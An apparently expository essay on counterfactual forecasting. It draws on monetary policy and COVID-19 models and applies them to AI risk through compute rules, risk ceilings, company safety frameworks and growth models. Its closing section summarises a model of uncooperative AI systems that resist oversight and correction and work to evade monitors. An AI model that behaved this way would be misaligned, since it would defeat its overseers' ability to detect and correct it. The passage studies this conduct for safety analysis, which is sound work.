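In the middle row, firms still expect a 2-point increase next year, so they postpone investment because of an increase that won't happen. In *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, Wolf identifies the same fault in the Sims and Zha method generally, since it implies that people always expect the old rule to return in the next period.

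An economist can calculate the last row without knowing any of the equations that produced the table. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Measure what happens after an oil shock under the old rule: output falls by 3% and then 2%.
2. Measure the effect of past surprises that took effect at once. A cut of 1 point raises output by 0.5% this year.
3. Measure the effect of past announcements about the future. A cut of 1 point announced for next year raises output by 0.5% in both years.
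4. Find the combination of the two that produces the desired interest rates. To cancel both increases, the economist needs a 2-point cut now and a 2-point cut announced now for next year.
5. Add the effects. Output this year is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1%, and output next year is −2 + 1 = −1%.

The central bank announces everything at the start, so there are no surprises later. The method works because firms in this example care about the interest rates they expect and not about the reason for them. A new rule that keeps rates flat therefore affects firms the same way as a set of announced exceptions to the old rule.

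The new policy can also be a rule that reacts to events, for example one that sets the interest rate at $\tilde\phi$ times inflation. Let $i$ and $\pi$ be the lists of interest rates and inflation rates after the oil shock under the old rule. Let $\nu$ be the list of immediate and announced surprises, and let $\Theta_i$ and $\Theta_\pi$ be tables of their measured effects on interest rates and inflation. The economist then has to find the $\nu$ that solves

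$$i + \Theta_i\,\nu = \tilde\phi\,(\pi + \Theta_\pi\,\nu)$$

The left side is the interest rate after the surprises, and the right side is what the new rule requires. With two years, there are two equations and two unknowns. A longer period needs more kinds of surprise, in principle one for each future date the central bank could make an announcement about.

McKay and Wolf prove the general result under two main assumptions. The economy must be approximately linear, so that doubling a surprise doubles its effect, and policy must affect people only through its current and expected future settings. They also assume that each rule leads to a single outcome, and that the new rule reacts only to things economists can observe. Many standard economic models satisfy these conditions. The second main assumption fails if people infer something about the economy from policy, for example by taking a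 rate increase as a sign that the central bank knows something bad about inflation. The linear approximation also makes the method unsuitable for permanent changes such as a new inflation target.

Economists don't have measurements for every possible announcement, so McKay and Wolf use two series of past policy surprises, one with brief effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects, and choose the combination that comes closest to the new rule. They could reproduce several rules quite accurately, including one that targets total spending in the economy. The exception was a fixed interest rate, which freezes the policy response and is the easiest policy to put into a model, but had the least support from the evidence.

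Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, finds the older method of period-by-period surprises most credible for short windows and moderate interventions, when people have little reason to revise their expectations. Paths announced at the start handle expectations consistently but require evidence on more kinds of policy surprise. Wang applies these ideas to oil shocks with interest rates pegged for 3, 12 or 24 months, and again finds that policy involves a trade-off between lost output and inflation.

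### An epidemic without caution

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, a set of projections for COVID-19. If nobody took any measures against the disease, they expected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, with 81% of both populations infected. They called this case unlikely because it assumed no government controls and no spontaneous changes in behaviour. They also modelled milder measures, such as isolating the sick and shielding the elderly, which together roughly halved the projected deaths.

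The larger figures were useful as a warning because they showed how dangerous the virus was to a population that carried on as normal. They were much less useful as a baseline for judging governments, because they held both government policy and people's own behaviour fixed. The difference between 510,000 and the number who died under a lockdown therefore includes the effect of people protecting themselves as well as the effect of the lockdown.

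In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate the effect of government orders from the effect of people choosing to stay away. They used mobile-phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020, when visits fell by 60 percentage points. They compared businesses in the same commuting area but on different sides of a boundary, where only one side had a stay-at-home order. The orders explained only 7 of the 60 points. Most people had started to stay away before the orders came, and visits fell more where more people had died.

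The comparison is strong evidence against crediting government orders with the whole change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that lockdowns prevented only 7/60 of the deaths that people's caution and the orders prevented together. It measures visits to shops rather than infections, and the orders also closed workplaces and stopped large gatherings. It also misses any effect that an order had on both sides of a boundary, for example by frightening people in the next county.

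In June 2020, a prominent study by Seth Flaxman and colleagues, many of them at Imperial College London, estimated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries. Their model attributed changes in transmission to those measures and assumed that behaviour would not have changed without them. They acknowledged that people would have become more careful anyway, so the model overstated how many would have died without the measures.

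Epidemiologists repaired the problem by letting contacts respond to deaths, as Joshua Weitz and colleagues did in a 2020 paper on awareness and epidemics. In a simple version, the number of people whom each infected person infects is

$$R = \frac{2.4}{1 + D/500}$$

where $D$ is the number of deaths per day. With no deaths, each case leads to 2.4 others, the central value in Report 9. At 500 deaths a day, people have halved their risky contacts. While few people are immune, the epidemic stops growing when $R = 1$, which happens at 700 deaths a day. It then tends to level off, or to rise and fall around that level, instead of racing to a single huge peak.

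Suppose the government now issues an order that cuts transmission by 30%, on top of whatever people do themselves. The order lowers $R$ from 2.4 to 1.68 before people respond. Once they do, the epidemic levels off at 340 deaths a day. The order prevents about 360 deaths a day, a little over half. People relax somewhat as deaths fall, which offsets part of its effect. With behaviour frozen, $R$ would stay at 1.68, and a modeller would conclude that the order had only slowed a fast-growing epidemic. Freezing behaviour exaggerates the total effect of a strict lockdown, but it can also make a weaker measure look nearly useless.

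### Applying these lessons to AI

AI forecasters can copy Hamilton and Herrera by listing the surprises that their freeze requires. In the small model's five-year freeze, these are the yearly shortfalls in effort: 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 units. Every missing unit has the same lasting effect on knowledge, so if effort typically differs from its predicted level by one unit a year, Leeper and Zha's score is the total shortfall divided by the square root of the number of years. A two-year freeze scores $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.7$, a three-year freeze $4/\sqrt{3} = 2.3$, and a five-year freeze $26/\sqrt{5} = 11.6$. The two-year freeze is modest, but by the third year developers and governments would have good reason to think that something fundamental had changed, and the forecaster needs to say how they would react.

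Here too, no single law or organisation can claim credit for the full effect of the usual response, which in the small model keeps the risk 13.2 points below the frozen-effort figure. If a safety law supplies a quarter of all effort and the rest would have happened anyway, the law is responsible for only 2.3 points, like the longtermists in the earlier example. A government that measured the law's effect against the frozen-effort figure would overstate it nearly sixfold.

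Publishing an estimate can also change the outcome it estimates. Report 9 appeared a week before the British government told people to stay at home, and it would be strange to treat the lower death toll that followed as evidence that the report was wrong. A frightening estimate of AI risk could likewise prompt new safety work. It could also have effects before any policy changes, as in Chemla and Hennessy's tax example. If investors expect the estimate to lead to strict regulation, they may cut spending on AI at once, and a forecaster could mistake the cut for a sign that the technology was stalling.

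McKay and Wolf's method is much harder to transfer. They had decades of Federal Reserve surprises to draw on, including both immediate policy changes and news about future policy. No comparable series exists for safety effort. Developers have often changed their safety budgets and rules, but usually in response to capability, competition or public alarm, so these changes are not the independent surprises that the method needs. Both of the method's main assumptions are also doubtful. If a leading developer suddenly doubles its safety budget, rivals may infer that it has seen something alarming in its own systems, and they would then be responding to that information as well as to the extra safety work. And risk in the small model depends on the ratio of capability to knowledge, which is far from linear when capability grows sixteenfold. Replacing a flat effort path with a policy rule at least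 gives people in the model something definite to expect, but the forecaster still has to guess how they would respond.

The largest difference is in how often the outcome can be observed. Economists see a new figure for output every few months, and epidemiologists could count COVID-19 deaths every day in thousands of places. An AI catastrophe happens at most once, and if it is bad enough, nobody will be left to improve the model. Years without one also provide very little evidence. If the hazard rate were constant at $h$, the chance of getting through ten years would be $\exp(-10h)$, so ten safe years would rule out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above about 30% a year. The small model's rates run from 2% to 10.7%, so such a record could not distinguish the frozen-effort column from the response-function column. Forecasters can study smaller, more frequent incidents, but they then have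 to assume how those incidents relate to catastrophe, and they have no past catastrophes to check that assumption against.

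## Fixing a policy rule instead of a level of effort

A forecaster can hold a policy rule fixed instead of a level of effort, and let effort change as the rule directs. For example, they could estimate the risk if developers keep a quarter of their compute for safety research, or the risk if nobody trains a stronger system before its safeguards have passed an audit. In both cases effort can rise, and a reader can picture a board or a government bringing the situation about. But a rule fixes only some quantities, and people may not follow it.

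### Shares, triggers and risk caps

Some rules fix an allocation, such as the share of a company's compute that goes to safety research. Others depend on capability, for example by requiring stronger safeguards once a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A rule can also cap the risk itself and leave developers to work out how to stay under the cap.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow its leading AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a regulator could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A milder version sets minimum compute shares, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. A third option would let companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, or only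 with models below a set level of capability. The most ambitious option would cap each company's existential risk, for example at 1% per month. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates.

AI Futures Project expects the risk cap to work best if a government can run it competently. Fixed compute shares gain most of their extra time while systems are still fairly weak, but a month is worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A risk cap also rewards a company for switching to a safer design, which a compute rule doesn't. But auditors can check a compute share far more easily than a risk estimate. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

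AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with figures given "for the sake of example". At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Under the cap, which AI Futures Project calls a safety-case regime, the chance falls to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. With three leading companies, the 40% averages roughly 1% per company per month.

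Three companies that each carry a 1% risk per month do reach a total risk of 40% after 17 months. But if the cap stretched development to 30 months, the same monthly rate would produce a total risk of 59%, and keeping the total at 40% would require an average of about 0.6% per company per month. So a monthly cap doesn't determine the total risk without a specified duration.

### A model of development under a rule

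The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built these figures into a model of a developer that divides its compute $K$ among customers, capability research and safety research. Compute doubles every six months. With $C$ for capability and $S$ for safety knowledge, as before, and a dot for the change per month, the main equations are

$$\dot C = \phi(C)\sqrt{xK}, \qquad \dot S = a\,\sigma\,y(s), \qquad \lambda = [\,r(C) + k(C)\,\dot C\,]\,e^{-S}$$

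Capability $C$ runs from 0, when AI automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms the top experts. It grows faster when the developer gives capability research a larger share $x$ of compute, but quadrupling that compute only doubles the speed. The factor $\phi(C)$ represents AI's help with research. For the same compute, this help makes progress ten times as fast at $C = 1$ as at $C = 0$.

Knowledge grows by $\sigma$ a month when safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, and $y(s)$ adjusts this for other shares $s$. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the developer also learns from the systems it has deployed. The rest has diminishing returns, so putting all compute into safety research makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so Gan varies its productivity $a$, scaled so that $a = 1$ fits AI Futures Project's figures.

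The hazard rate $\lambda$ has two sources. Using a system of capability $C$ carries a danger of $r(C)$ a month, and advancing to a stronger system carries a danger of $k(C)$ per unit of progress. Knowledge reduces both. Every 0.69 units of knowledge halves the hazard, and a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard when $a = 1$. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which leaves the danger of advancing unchanged but keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if people learn enough in the extra time.

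At full speed, the developer puts half of its compute into capability research. Capability then covers the upper half of its range in the last 3 of the 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. The hazard rate climbs from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. (A rate of 1.20 lasting a whole month would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe in that month.) In a frozen counterfactual that keeps safety knowledge at zero while capability follows its usual path, the final rate would be 5.6 a month.

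Learning in the main version of the model depends only on the share of compute, so it doesn't speed up even though safety compute grows eightfold over the 18 months.

### What each rule leaves open

Gan's Proposition 1 shows that an allocation rule and a risk ceiling leave different things uncertain. If a rule sets the compute shares without reference to safety knowledge or hazard, capability reaches each level on the same date however productive safety research turns out to be, because the equation for capability contains neither $S$ nor $a$. For example, with 7.7% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, development always finishes in month 30, but the risk depends on $a$.

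A ceiling fixes the highest permitted hazard rate and lets the dates vary. Gan uses a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be 2.82 a month from being in use alone, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it that far takes $\ln 57 \approx 4.05$ units of knowledge, and the developer can't learn faster than $0.236a$ units a month even with all its compute. The time $T$ to finish development is therefore at least

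$$T \ge \frac{4.05}{0.236\,a} \approx \frac{17.2}{a} \text{ months}$$

In practice it takes longer, because the developer also needs compute to advance. Gan simulated a developer that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling and moves the saved compute into safety research. This delays development by up to 12 months at $a = 1$, 33 months at half that productivity and 76 months at a quarter.

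The table below shows how much several rules change the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed, in percentage points. Gan adjusted each rule in each version of the model so that its longest delay is one year.

| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research speeds up with total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 | −70.9 |
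| Pause, with the saved compute going to safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −67.8 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −16.6 |
| Older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | −36.0 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | −73.7 |

The ceiling does little in the main scenario because the hazard at full speed doesn't reach it until month 13. The developer slows down only then, when waiting is already dangerous and less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research is weak, the ceiling even makes catastrophe more likely, because a low hazard rate can add up to more risk than a high one if it lasts long enough.

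Most of the apparent disagreement between these results and AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late comes from one assumption. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research achieves the same amount at every level of capability. If it achieves more as compute grows, or if its productivity triples as AI improves, the ceiling does slightly better than minimum shares. AI Futures Project expects more capable AI to help with safety research, so its preference is consistent with the model, but nobody has measured whether that help will be large enough.

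An allocation rule can also do harm. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring older models for AI research raises it by 16.8. This happens because the developer passes through the same dangerous levels of capability more slowly without learning anything.

### A year of learning before development

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. Under the deadline, no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Since the regulator doesn't know $a$, both promises have to hold for every value it can't rule out. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the deadline allows at most 30. By the inequality above, no rule can satisfy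 both if $a$ is below $17.2/30 \approx 0.57$.

One rule comes fairly close to this limit:

1. For 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research, and capability stands still.
2. Compute quadruples in that year, so an eighth of it now equals the half that capability research would have used a year earlier.
3. The developer repeats the full-speed path exactly a year late with that eighth, and puts the remaining seven eighths into safety research.

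This rule keeps both promises if productivity, $a$, is at least 0.69. At $a = 1$, it leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At $a = 0.69$, it leaves an 8% chance, and the chance at full speed would be above 75%. For $a$ between 0.57 and 0.69, the model doesn't determine whether any rule would work.

The developer would have to serve no customers for 30 months, which few companies could survive, so a rule could achieve the 8% risk but a company would be unlikely to accept it. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below 1 could use a gentler version, with 7.5 months of learning and almost 39% of compute for customers afterwards. This version has the same 8% risk but gives up only 4.1% of the value of five years of services, instead of 13%. Both versions depend on early knowledge still being useful for much stronger systems. If half of that knowledge loses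 its value as AI advances, the 12-month version needs a productivity of at least 1.07.

### What calibration holds fixed

The inputs to this model are judgements, as Gan acknowledges, and even the productivity of safety research is derived from one. Gan treats AI Futures Project's 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and solves for the productivity that would produce it, which gives the 8.3% reduction in hazard per month. If AI Futures Project had used 60% in its example, the same calculation would have given 3.6%.

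An analyst must also judge what to hold fixed when an input changes. Suppose safety research were half as productive. With what Gan calls fixed hazards, AI is as dangerous as before and people learn less about controlling it, so the risk at full speed rises from 75% to 93.5%. With normalised hazards, the analyst keeps the risk at 75%. AI must then be less dangerous than the analyst had thought, because weaker research would otherwise raise the risk. The final hazard rate without any safety knowledge would be 2.6 a month instead of 5.6.

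The choice between fixed and normalised hazards can reverse the conclusion about whether the risk ceiling helps. At half productivity, the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 93.5% to 88.1% with fixed hazards, but raises it from 75% to 81.6% with normalised hazards. Two analysts could reach opposite conclusions while both claiming to be "holding everything else constant".

Fixed hazards correspond to an intervention that changes the productivity of safety research but not the technology. Normalised hazards suit a forecaster who trusts the 75% but suspects that safety research was always less productive than assumed. This forecaster has to infer the danger again from the same evidence, much as someone using Pearl's procedure infers background conditions before changing an equation. Researchers who vary a parameter should therefore say whether they are modelling a change in the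 world or only correcting a belief about it.

Gan also recalculated the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The limits stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion each time, to 0.0102 a month at 25%, for example. The result therefore doesn't show that the limits are independent of how dangerous AI is. A regulator who kept the original ceiling would be making a much weaker commitment, and could meet it even if safety research were less productive.

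### Adopting a rule and following it

On two of the earlier tests, fixing a rule does better than freezing the level of effort. The forecaster can name what would enforce the rule, and people can know what to expect, as in McKay and Wolf's calculations for interest rates.

But Gan's model assumes that the developer follows the rule. A board or legislature can adopt a rule, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep following it for years. Models usually compute the risk if developers follow a rule, which is a different quantity from the risk if they adopt it.

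Company safety frameworks are mostly rules triggered by capability, but they leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No framework earned more than half marks for its commitment to stop development if safeguards fall short. Under xAI's, for instance, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are serious enough. A modeller can't replace the effort equation with a rule like this, because it doesn't determine what the company will do.

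Developers also reword their rules. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's February 2025 framework described what the company "would" do, while the August version mostly described what it "may" do. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example (a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress) from one of its thresholds. Several frameworks let a company consider its competitors' standards, so if one company relaxes its safeguards, others can relax theirs without breaking any rule. The study covers only published documents, and a company's practice could be better or worse.

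Anthropic went further and removed a central commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to levels of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The wording left some room for interpretation, because it was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment.

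Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company does not unconditionally promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, and its safety roadmap contains public goals rather than binding commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in regulation. Third, a single company might find the safeguards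 for the highest levels impossible to achieve. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

The old rule did affect behaviour while it lasted. Anthropic says the rule pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But the change damages the expectations that make an announced rule useful. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

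Smaller revisions are frequent too. Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy by the end of May 2026, an average of one every four or five months. A five-year forecast that assumes "Anthropic keeps its policy" therefore needs to specify which version.

Proposition 1 suggests why a promise to pause is particularly hard to keep. Anthropic's original commitment worked like a risk ceiling, since development would have had to wait until the safeguards were good enough. The length of the wait depended on how hard the safeguards were to build, which the company couldn't know when it made the promise. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the requirements to become very hard to meet alone. In Gan's simulations, too, the ceiling causes the longest delays when safety research is least productive, so developers would be most tempted to abandon it in the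 futures where safety is hardest. A forecaster who looks only at futures where the rule survives would therefore be selecting those where it was easy to comply with, which is the same error as conditioning on low effort.

A company can also fully comply with a rule without slowing down. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that the accord would not slow competing developers in its model, because each may still put as much compute into capability research as it likes. If one developer adopts a slower pace on its own, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

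A rule agreed between countries can stop being worth keeping even if its terms stay the same. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a country secretly resumes development, the faster it would pass the frozen frontier and the less time the other side would have to respond. In an example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), both sides have reason to keep a pause for just under 19 months, or for almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. AI Futures Project's international plan includes a five-year pause, which is longer than either. A national risk ceiling can also backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. It can lower the leading country's own risk but raise the world's, because it slows the leader so late that the rival catches up at a dangerous stage.

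In the small model, the five-year risk is 13.2% if people follow the earlier policy rule. It is 16.5% if they spend a year arguing about whether capability has reached 4, the level that triggers the extra effort, and 22.7%, the frozen-effort figure, if they never act on the rule. If these three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the risk after adopting the rule is 16.1%. That is 2.9 points higher than if people were certain to follow the rule on time. Estimating those probabilities requires a view of how developers and governments react to capabilities and to one another, so effort is an equilibrium outcome that the rule alone can't set.

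## Fixing the way effort responds to capabilities

A forecaster can also leave the effort equation alone, change only capabilities, and let developers and governments react as they usually do. The forecaster then doesn't have to explain what keeps effort down or predict whether a company will stick to its written policy. But they do have to know the response function and assume that it stays the same while AI changes a great deal.

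### Safety that improves with time or with technology

The December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a short example of what happens when safety does not respond to technology. It sets the hazard rate to $h = A x$, where $A$ is the level of technology and $x$ is risk exposure, which falls as policies and safety tools improve. It fixes exposure by date, at $x = (1+t)^{-2}$, and compares slower and faster growth in technology.

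Suppose that $t$ is in centuries and that technology grows as $A = (1+t)^{0.5}$. The cumulative hazard over all time is

$$H = \int_0^\infty (1+t)^{0.5-2}\,dt = 2$$

so the chance of surviving forever is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$ instead, the hazard rate is $(1+t)^{-0.5}$. This falls too slowly for the total to be finite, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

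The same history also fits a different account of safety. On the original path $1+t$ equals $A^2$, so $(1+t)^{-2}$ equals $A^{-4}$ at every date. Perhaps exposure fell because technology advanced, and not because time passed. If we hold the function $x = A^{-4}$ fixed and speed up technology in the same way, the hazard rate becomes $A^{-3} = (1+t)^{-4.5}$. The cumulative hazard is then $1/3.5 = 0.29$, and the chance of survival is about 75%. (This calculation is an extension of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example and does not appear in their paper.)

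| Technology | What exposure depends on | Survival for 100 years | Survival for 1,000 years | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | Either | 55.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% |
| Faster path | Date | 43.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Faster path | Technology | 77.1% | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| Halted at $A = 1$ | Date | 60.7% | 40.3% | 36.8% |
| Halted at $A = 1$ | Technology | 36.8% | Below 0.1% | 0% |

Faster technology is fatal in the long run if exposure depends on the date, but a great improvement if exposure depends on technology. Similarly, a permanent halt lets safety catch up if safety improves with time, but if safety improves only with technology, a halt leaves people facing the same danger every year until something goes wrong.

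AI safety probably depends on both time and the level of technology. A legislature takes months or years to pass a law however fast AI is advancing, but researchers can't study how a model deceives its overseers until they have a model that can. If exposure is $x = (1+t)^{-a}A^{-b}$, every combination with $a + b/2 = 2$ fits the original history perfectly. With $b = 1$, a 1% rise in technology cuts exposure by 1%, so technology drops out of the hazard rate and its speed makes no difference. Faster progress is safer if $b$ is above 1 and more dangerous if it is below 1. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much further exposure would fall at a given date if technology were more advanced, and can't learn this from a single history in which time and technology moved together.

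When exposure depends on technology alone, the hazard rate does too. Acceleration then changes only how long people spend at each level of technology:

$$H = \int \frac{h(A)}{dA/dt}\,dA$$

If technology passes through every level twice as fast, the cumulative hazard halves. In the example it falls from 2 to 1, and the probability of survival rises from 13.5% to 36.8%.

This argument requires safety to keep up with capability immediately. In the small model used earlier, it lags because knowledge takes time to build up. Suppose capability quadruples every year instead of doubling, and people still set effort equal to capability. The hazard rate when capability reaches 16 is then 2.9%, compared with 2.0% on the slower path. The chance of a catastrophe on the way to 16 still falls, from 9.5% to 7.3%, because getting there takes three years instead of five. But the chance over five years rises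 to 12.7%, because by then capability has reached 256. A forecaster who holds the response function fixed therefore has to say whether the estimate runs until a date or until a level of capability.

### A planner who grows richer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner go on to derive the response instead of assuming it. They imagine a planner who chooses exposure $x$, between 0 and 1, at every moment. Technology makes consumption of up to $A$ possible, and the planner allows $Ax$ of it. The rest goes on safety, either as spending or as income that people give up by banning dangerous processes. The hazard rate is

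$$h = \bar h\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\ \beta > 1$$

where $\bar h$ is a constant. At a given exposure, better technology is always more dangerous. But because $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, a society that keeps its consumption constant and spends all further growth on safety can bring the hazard down.

The planner compares the benefit of 1% more consumption with the harm from the extra risk. When they are equal,

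$$(Ax)^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,h\,v$$

where $v$ is the value of civilisation's future and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Early on, people are poor enough for the left side to be larger even with no precautions at all. The planner sets $x = 1$, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, another unit of consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner starts to cut exposure.

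If $\gamma$ is above 1, the value of the future approaches an upper limit, and the equation then makes the hazard rate proportional to $(Ax)^{1-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1.5$, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the result an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a hypothesis in economics that some problems get worse and then better as countries grow richer. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

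In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They choose the other parameters so that the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks roughly 25 years from now. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. In the long run, exposure falls by 1.2% a year and the hazard by 0.4%, while consumption still grows by 0.8%. If the planner never reacted, the hazard would keep growing by 2% a year and nobody would survive. Acceleration has a small benefit in this model, where a sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

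If people expect faster growth later, the future is worth more, so the planner accepts less risk even before technology changes. Exposure therefore depends on expectations as well as current technology, and a forecaster who fits a curve relating safety effort to current capability would miss this.

In a December 2025 revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner restate the result in terms of the rate of technological growth that minimises risk, which they find is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, a society doesn't have to choose between consumption and safety.

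Several of their assumptions are hard to apply to AI. The 2024 version considers a balanced acceleration, in which dangerous and protective technologies both arrive sooner, but faster progress in AI alone could bring forward new dangers without bringing forward the institutions that deal with them.

As in Gan's model, the danger may come from advancing to stronger systems as well as from using them. To model this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power $\zeta$. If policy doesn't respond, faster progress lowers the total risk when $\zeta$ is below 1 and raises it when $\zeta$ is above 1. Once the planner has begun to cut exposure, the threshold for a brief acceleration rises to $1 + \beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 with the simulation's values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Much of that increase comes from assuming that one safety measure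 can cover many experiments at once. This is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the planner responds optimally, which is the assumption most likely to fail. They acknowledge that a bad enough policy could overturn their result, and their example with exposure fixed by date is such a case. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are.

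Even an optimal planner might reduce the priority of safety as AI advances. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the ratio of safety compute to compute for customers falls during development, partly because the danger ends with the development period, so new knowledge has less and less risk left to reduce. The model also weights services to customers equally at every date, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner cares less about extra consumption as society gets richer. So a modeller can't assume even the direction of the response without specifying what people want and when the danger ends.

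### Monitoring that responds and people who don't

In 2026 the AI research group EleutherAI published a model of the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI, in which part of the response can change and part is constant. Cooperative labour helps produce systems that people can oversee and correct, uncooperative labour produces systems that resist oversight and correction, and each kind tends to reproduce itself. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

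Developers and cooperative AI systems build up detect-and-fix coverage $m$, a stock of monitors, filters and corrections to training data. Against it stands a stock $e$ of ways for misbehaviour to escape notice. The share of misbehaviour that the monitors catch is

$$O = \frac{m}{m+e}$$

and developers can suppress only the part of this that they have also fixed. $m$ grows as people and cooperative systems work on monitoring. $e$ grows because larger and more automated projects are harder to watch, and because uncooperative systems work on evasion. The response can therefore weaken itself. As the uncooperative share rises, less labour goes into monitoring and more into avoiding it.

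In the central version, 5% of AI labour starts out uncooperative and monitors catch half of the misbehaviour. The uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. Tripling the effort on monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast, would keep the share below 10%.

EleutherAI holds human labour constant in the model for simplicity, but expects it to change in reality as investment in AI changes. Because human labour is fixed, its share of the work shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows, so making human developers less error-prone or better at monitoring doesn't change the model's long-run outcome.

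The leakage rate is constant too, at about 6% of the labour that goes into reproducing cooperative systems. EleutherAI estimated it by assuming that leakage and suppression balance today. If the true rate were half as high, the uncooperative share would stay below 10%. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, leakage rises sharply and later falls. EleutherAI thinks leakage changes too much in that scenario and too little in its own model. It interprets the scenario's most dangerous stage as 90% leakage. If leakage jumped to that level, developers would need to become 30 times as good at both monitoring and fixing to keep the uncooperative share just above 10%.

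EleutherAI acknowledges that most of its parameters come from processes it doesn't model. In its view, whether this is a weakness depends on whether one trusts models of those processes more than extrapolations of straight-line trends.

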